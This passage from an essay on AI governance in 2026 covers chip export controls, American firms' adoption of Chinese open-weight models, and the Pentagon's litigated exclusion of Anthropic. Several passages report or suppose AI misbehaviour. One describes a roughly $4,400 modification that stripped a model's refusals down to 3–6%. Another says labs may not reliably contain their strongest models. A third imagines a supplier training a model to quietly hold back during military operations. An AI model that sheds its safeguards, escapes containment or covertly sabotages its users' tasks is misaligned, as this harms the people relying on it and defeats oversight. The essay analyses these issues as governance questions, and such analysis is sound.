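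As far as hacking is concerned, Anthropic probably had substantive control over who could use Mythos Preview in April. It kept the only copies that could have spread, had specific evidence of danger, and refused general release until it had built the safeguards it had asked for. The case for such control is weaker for the models it now uses internally. Amodei may well understand that AI is speeding up the work and know that he will answer for it, but if employees are right that they cannot reliably contain the strongest models, perhaps nobody at the company can know what those models will do to the next ones.

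## Chip controls and the spread of Chinese open-weight models

Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview because it held the only copies. But in September 2026, five months after the restriction, an American AI developer reported that a model anyone could download built complete exploits about as well, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026). That model came from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations it names.

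The United States has tried to slow Chinese AI companies by limiting their access to advanced chips. If control over computing power also brings control over which traits spread among AI models, a government could steer the whole population of models by limiting access to chips, without inspecting any of the models.

### The argument from computing power

Developers need computing power to train a model, and users need it to run one. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early and detailed argument for governing AI through its hardware. They point to four properties of AI chips:

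- Governments can detect them, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in data centres that are usually visible from above.
- Whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, whereas anyone who has downloaded a file can copy it.
- Officials can count chips and measure their performance.
- Few companies supply them. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips.

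Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties would help governments see who is developing AI, enforce rules, and influence "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom".

This claim is more modest than one about control over traits, and they acknowledge its limits. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models it runs. Running a single copy of a model takes so little computing power that nobody can reliably find every copy once the weights have spread. They conclude that governments must regulate the development of the most dangerous models, because rules about deployment would not be enough. Their argument is therefore much stronger before a model exists than after its release.

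### US chip controls in late 2026

The US introduced its chip controls in October 2022 and has expanded them unevenly since. They are meant to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop and run frontier models for military and civilian purposes, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In January 2026 the US government loosened its chip export controls. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse to license sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began reviewing each application individually. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended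 on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

In November the government tightened the controls again. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which the existing rules did not clearly prevent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to have a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China with computing power equivalent to more than 570 chips of the kind the January rule covers. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. The bureau says advanced models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

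The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The repealed rule would have controlled certain model weights as well as the chips used to train models.

### What a chip licence can respond to

Under the January rule, an exporter must report how powerful the chips are and how many it has sold in the US. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users linked to China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips. Officials can use this information to estimate how large a training run the buyer could carry out.

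None of these conditions concerns how the resulting model behaves. Suppose two Chinese companies each apply for 10,000 chips. One will train its model to refuse to help with hacking, and the other will not. If their applications are otherwise identical, the bureau has no basis for treating them differently, and it has to decide before either model exists.

The November rule comes closer to distinguishing between uses of the computing power, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. The bureau considers them a smaller threat to national security. But the exemption covers systems that keep users scrolling against their interests as well as those that help them find products.

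Some traits can also be changed cheaply after training. Zhipu's model originally had a refusal rate of about 95%. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report describes a modification that cut the rate to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for eight chips for about eleven days. Controls aimed at data centres with hundreds of chips would not detect a modification this small.

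Developers can also copy abilities from another company's model by training on its answers, a technique called distillation. In September, three US agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had done this to American models on an industrial scale. The developers still needed chips, but no one can tell from the number of chips whose model's answers they trained on.

### What American companies chose

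On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had requested documents and briefings from three companies. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

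The chairmen found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. American developers offered few comparable open-weight models. The best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed.

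Bot Mutiny, citing the committees' findings, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading website for open models. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in March that Qwen had the largest family of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The paper describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption.

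Downloads are an imperfect measure of fitness. A hobbyist may download a model and never use it, while a company can serve millions of customers from one copy. Spending is no better a guide. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the US, which reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China but also means that export controls do not limit the computing power available to run Qwen there. A Chinese model can therefore run on American chips and spread through the American economy even if its developer struggles to buy those chips.

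The chairmen compare the situation to that of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. The chairmen make a stronger point when they observe that companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products, because a company that buys such a product may not know the model is there.

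The report makes 12 recommendations, which Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises. They include:

- building American open-weight models;
- setting a standard for recording where models come from, along with an "AI bill of materials";
- barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- evaluating Chinese models systematically.

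### From Kimi to Composer 2

The history of Composer 2 shows where people could still have stopped a model from spreading. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi model, and Anysphere used them to build Composer 2, which it released in March 2026. The public learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only after an outside developer identified it.

| Stage | Who chose | Who could still refuse or withdraw the model |
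|---|---|---|
| Training | Moonshot | Moonshot, or a state able to deny it enough chips |
| Publication | Moonshot | Moonshot or the Chinese government, until others had copies |
| Download | Anysphere and every other downloader | Each downloader, for its own copy |
| Modification | Anysphere | Anysphere, for Composer 2 only |
| Use | Programmers who picked Composer 2 | Anysphere, for all its customers, or each programmer individually |

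Moonshot's decision to publish the weights was the last one that applied to every copy. It could later delete its own files or change the terms for new versions, but it could not recall copies that others had already downloaded. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This may influence companies that fear a lawsuit, but it will do little to deter criminals.

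When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could reverse it within days because people used the model through OpenAI's servers. A developer that publishes weights can't correct a model this way, so meeting the tracking condition depends much more on what the developer learns before release. If a serious fault appears only when millions of people use the model, the developer will discover it too late to withdraw the model.

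Open release gives users some control. A company that dislikes a trait in an open-weight model can try to train it out, which customers of a closed model usually cannot do. The cheap methods used to remove safeguards could also help a careful buyer add them. But each improvement affects only the copies users apply it to.

### What the controls may have achieved

The spread of Chinese models does not show that chip controls failed, because China might have produced more or stronger models without them. The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* quotes the congressional commission's view that Chinese developers stay close to the frontier "despite significant compute constraints", which suggests the constraints are real.

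Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how much policy could affect the gap in computing power. If the US strictly enforced its chip controls and ended H200 sales, it would have 12 times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies could use, instead of six times. Under a looser policy, the ratio would fall from a peak of seven in 2027 to between three and five by 2030. Even under strict enforcement, it could fall to five by 2030 if China greatly expanded its own chip production.

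Such a gap could matter for hacking ability, which has tended to improve as developers use more computing power. If chip controls delayed Zhipu's model by even a few months, they gave Anthropic's partners more time to repair their software. Controlling computing power may therefore give a government some influence over when a dangerous ability spreads. It is much less clear why fewer chips would make a model more honest or less prone to flattery.

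A government could also make access to computing power conditional on how models behave. Sastry and colleagues discuss measures such as monitoring what data centres run, in ways that protect privacy, and requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. A licence might require the buyer to submit each model for safety tests before publishing it, just as the January rule requires a laboratory to test the chips. Decisions about which models to release could then depend on the models' traits.

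Such conditions would be hard to enforce once the chips had reached China, where the main penalty would be refusing the next shipment. They would be easier to enforce on rented chips, since a data centre's operator can cut off a customer at any time. Rhodium's looser policy would route Chinese companies' remote access through large American cloud companies. This would narrow the gap in computing power, but it might give the US more influence over how Chinese developers train and test their models.

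### Control by buyers, by the licensing state and over the whole population

Of these groups, the buyers most plausibly have substantive control. Airbnb could have refused Qwen, and presumably would have if the model had been slow, expensive or bad at answering guests. It can judge these traits in its own customer service instead of relying on a benchmark. Chesky has discussed the choice in public, so he probably knows that others may hold him responsible for it, but he may not understand what the company's tests leave out.

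The case is weaker for traits that ordinary tests miss. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. A company that tested only everyday requests would have made the same choice no matter how serious this fault was. Before Composer 2's origin became public, programmers who used it could reject it for writing bad code, but not because it was built on Kimi.

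The US government can refuse to license chip exports, and its decisions respond to who the buyer is, where the chips will go and how many there are. These may be reasonable proxies for military danger. But the process has not always responded to evidence that buyers were evading the controls. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. The department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November, after the affair had become a public scandal. If the reports are accurate, the department had good reason to act months before it did.

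Responsibility for the November rule is also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, although the bureau issues the licences. Outsiders therefore know where to direct questions about the rule's purpose. But the officials who review applications may regard its gaps as the Treasury's responsibility, while those who wrote it may not learn how it works in practice. One official who understands both its purpose and its practical effects could still meet the tracing condition. Even then, the government would control the supply of chips but have only formal control over a trait such as flattery, because it would make the same licensing decisions whether or not the resulting models flattered people.

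Each buyer may have good reasons for choosing a model, but nobody could have refused the overall mix of published models that results, and nobody is responsible for it. Buyers favour cheap and adaptable models, and the models' other traits spread with them. One of these traits may be political bias. The House China Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* refers to federal tests in which leading Chinese models repeated narratives approved by the Communist Party far more often than comparable American systems did. A company that picks Qwen to summarise support calls may neither want this trait nor notice it, but its choice still helps Qwen spread.

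The chairmen's proposed ban would make federal use of models depend on their country of origin, which is another proxy. It would exclude a sound Chinese model and allow a faulty American one. Systematic evaluation would test models' traits directly, and a bill of materials would let buyers recognise a faulty model under a new name. Together, these measures would bring American buyers closer to substantive control, but they would not remove copies in use elsewhere.

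The Chinese government may soon have more power over future releases. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, reported in July that the government appeared to be moving towards restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. It could then stop a model from spreading abroad before anyone had downloaded it, unless the weights leaked. But it would be protecting a strategic asset, so its restrictions might track how valuable a model was to China rather than how dangerous it was to everyone else.

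## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Officials who license chips decide before a model exists, but a government can also choose among finished models when it buys them. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, barred Anthropic's Claude models from its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The Department said it was removing a security risk. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its public stance on AI safety. Anthropic sued, and two courts examined the government's reasons and disagreed about them. The litigation also required the government to produce internal documents of a kind that AI companies rarely publish about their own choices.

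### From a contract dispute to a ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might choose a target and launch a strike by itself. The Department nevertheless granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

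That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted to keep those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the Department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

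Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that the Department would designate the company and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He made formal determinations under two laws on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

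Anthropic challenged the first designation in California and the second in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, where the second law requires challenges to be filed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled on 27 August that it was unconstitutional retaliation. A week later Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation was still in force, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

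### A supplier that can alter its model

The government's argument starts from the fact that Anthropic limits Claude's use through training as well as contracts. As the majority explained in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the company trains Claude to follow a set of principles and to refuse certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work that government users requested. Nobody can fully inspect a large model, so a supplier could train the next version to hold back in some military situations, and officials might find out only during an operation. A company that thinks some lawful uses are wrong has a motive to do this, even if it wishes the country no harm.

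The Department also had more specific grounds for doubt. It had disagreed with Anthropic about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation that was already under way. Michael said that in December Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to their limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military by reserving control over lawful uses. The government also argued that ending its own purchases would not be enough, because Claude could still reach its systems through a subcontractor.

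Anthropic replied that once the Department has installed a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Department and its cloud providers test each version before deciding whether to use it. The refusals that the government repeatedly cited in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The disagreement over the overseas operation began with an executive's question to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection. Anthropic's lawyer said that the Department could choose not to buy the product if it disliked it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

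The government is right that a supplier could hide a change in a new version, and tests might miss it. But the same is true of every company that sells large models, and in California the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other opaque models. Doubt about its intentions set Anthropic apart. That doubt is relevant, but Anthropic's openness about its limits is weak evidence that it would commit sabotage. A company planning to sabotage the military would do better to sign the contract and say nothing. Excluding a supplier for stating its limits also gives other suppliers a reason to conceal theirs.

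The signature was also a proxy for what the Department needed, which was a model that would carry out its tasks. Signing a clause does not change what a model does. The Department could test for refusals directly, but it did not discuss in its records whether those tests were good enough.

### Security, speech or bargaining

If the Department designated Anthropic for security reasons, it would not have done so without a security concern, and it would have done so even if Anthropic had kept quiet. If the Department was punishing speech, it would have designated Anthropic even without a security concern, but not if the company had kept quiet. A third explanation is that the Department used the designation to force Anthropic to accept its terms. The table compares what each explanation predicts.

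| Would the Department still have designated Anthropic? | Security | Punishment for speech | Bargaining pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the terms but never criticises the Department in public | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic accepts the terms but keeps criticising the Department | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic refuses in public, but the Department can verify that no version of Claude will hold back | No | Yes | Yes |

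The outcome satisfies the tracking condition with respect to security only if the first explanation is correct. If either of the other two is correct, the outcome responds to reasons that motivated the officials but do not justify calling a company a security risk. The security and bargaining explanations make the same predictions in the first two rows, so a court that rules out punishment for speech has not shown that security was the reason.

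Hegseth's ultimatum fits the bargaining explanation well, since he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. His alternative was to use the Defense Production Act, which is for suppliers the country cannot do without. Lin thought neither this threat nor Michael's friendly email was consistent with a real fear of sabotage. Both fit better with a fear that Anthropic would withhold Claude when the military needed it, because a new contract could have addressed that risk.

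### How the two courts answered

The 2010 law that Lin applied covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that it was aimed at covert attacks, not open disagreement over a contract. On the constitutional claim, Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not just that it *could* have. This test is very close to the one for the tracking condition.

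Lin found that the government had not proved its case. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for two years while the Department praised the company and cleared it for secret work. Nobody had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a factor that raised the risk. He finished the memo one business day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion.

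The D.C. Circuit applied a 2018 law whose wider definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, so the supplier need not be an enemy. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that Claude posed such a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

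In Washington, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, and the majority found no causal connection. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Department gave it a large contract and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The Department acted only when the talks broke down. The majority read Hegseth's post, including its insults, as a complaint about the contract. The third judge, Karen Henderson, concluded that the law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not address the question of speech.

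Lin reasoned that the restrictions were too old to explain a sudden designation, and the majority noted that the advocacy was old too. Neither argument is decisive. The Department's demand for all lawful uses was new, which explains why old restrictions became a problem. On 26 February, Amodei rejected the terms and criticised the Department's position in the same public statement, so we cannot tell from the timing which of the two provoked the response.

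Michael's memo mainly warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He repeated the warning in a declaration to the California court on 17 March, but left it out of his next one a week later. The government later wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern" and relied instead on the risk of a sabotaged update, while still defending both designations. A decision can be justified without its main argument if the others are strong enough, but the government's willingness to drop this one without changing its decision gives some reason to doubt that the argument ever mattered much.

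The orders were also clearly too broad to track the security concern. Trump's order covered agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth's post covered contractors' non-military business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law authorised the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is harder to judge. It may have rested on a real worry about relying on Claude, on a wish to win the negotiation, or on both.

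The courts also differed in how far they deferred to the government. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, weighing financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Such caution is reasonable because judges know less about war than the military does and a mistake could cost lives. But a court that checks only whether the evidence supports a decision learns that the stated reasons could justify it, but not whether they were the actual reasons. Lin also accepted that she owed the government deference, but she required some concrete basis for suspecting sabotage and found none.

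### Who answered for the decision, and what they understood

Requirement (b) of the tracing condition, that someone understand that others may hold them responsible, is easier to verify here than at OpenAI or Anthropic. Both laws require the head of the agency to make the determination in writing. Hegseth did so, and had already said publicly that the decision was his and was final. Michael signed the analysis. Litigation also revealed documents that the government had not volunteered. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received one of the written determinations on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

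Responsibility was less clear outside the Department. The president was not a party to the California case, and the agencies that obeyed him had decided little themselves. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" because the president had said so. The heads of these agencies had authority over what their staff used, but several exercised only formal control, cutting off Claude within hours, apparently without asking whether it posed any risk to their own work.

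An official can sign and document a decision without meeting requirement (a), an understanding of the system and of the effects of using it. Michael claimed in his memo that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data, but an installed model does not change by itself. Lin concluded that the risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if the Department had consulted it first. The Department's rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to write the assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with the company, on the ground that his office had the relevant expertise. The documents contained statements that no less drastic measures were available, but no discussion of any.

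Tracing requires only that someone be in a position to understand, and Hegseth and Michael probably were, since the Department had tested Claude and Amodei was answering Michael's emails. The two officials therefore resemble the manager who never asks for the log of an agent's experiments, and responsibility can be traced to their failure to ask. The government might reply that it understood what mattered, that no buyer can know what a supplier will train into its next model, but the Department was willing to buy equally opaque models from other companies.

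Judicial review improved the understanding of the system, but only after the decision. Within weeks of the lawsuit, the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. Correcting the record helps judges and the public, but it improves the choice only if an official has to decide again with the better information. The 2018 law gives the supplier a chance to respond, and by early June the Department had reconsidered the exclusion, which remained in force. Lin set the first designation aside but left the Department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

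The original disagreement was partly about tracing as well. Anthropic knew how Claude tends to fail, while the military would answer for any strike. Knowledge and responsibility were divided in much the same way between the programmers and commanders of the imagined autonomous weapon. A company veto would have given power over operations to people who do not answer for them. Without the limits, officers might have relied on Claude for attacks that its developer considered it unfit to carry out. Either arrangement would need an officer who knew the model's weaknesses and accepted responsibility for using it. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised them.
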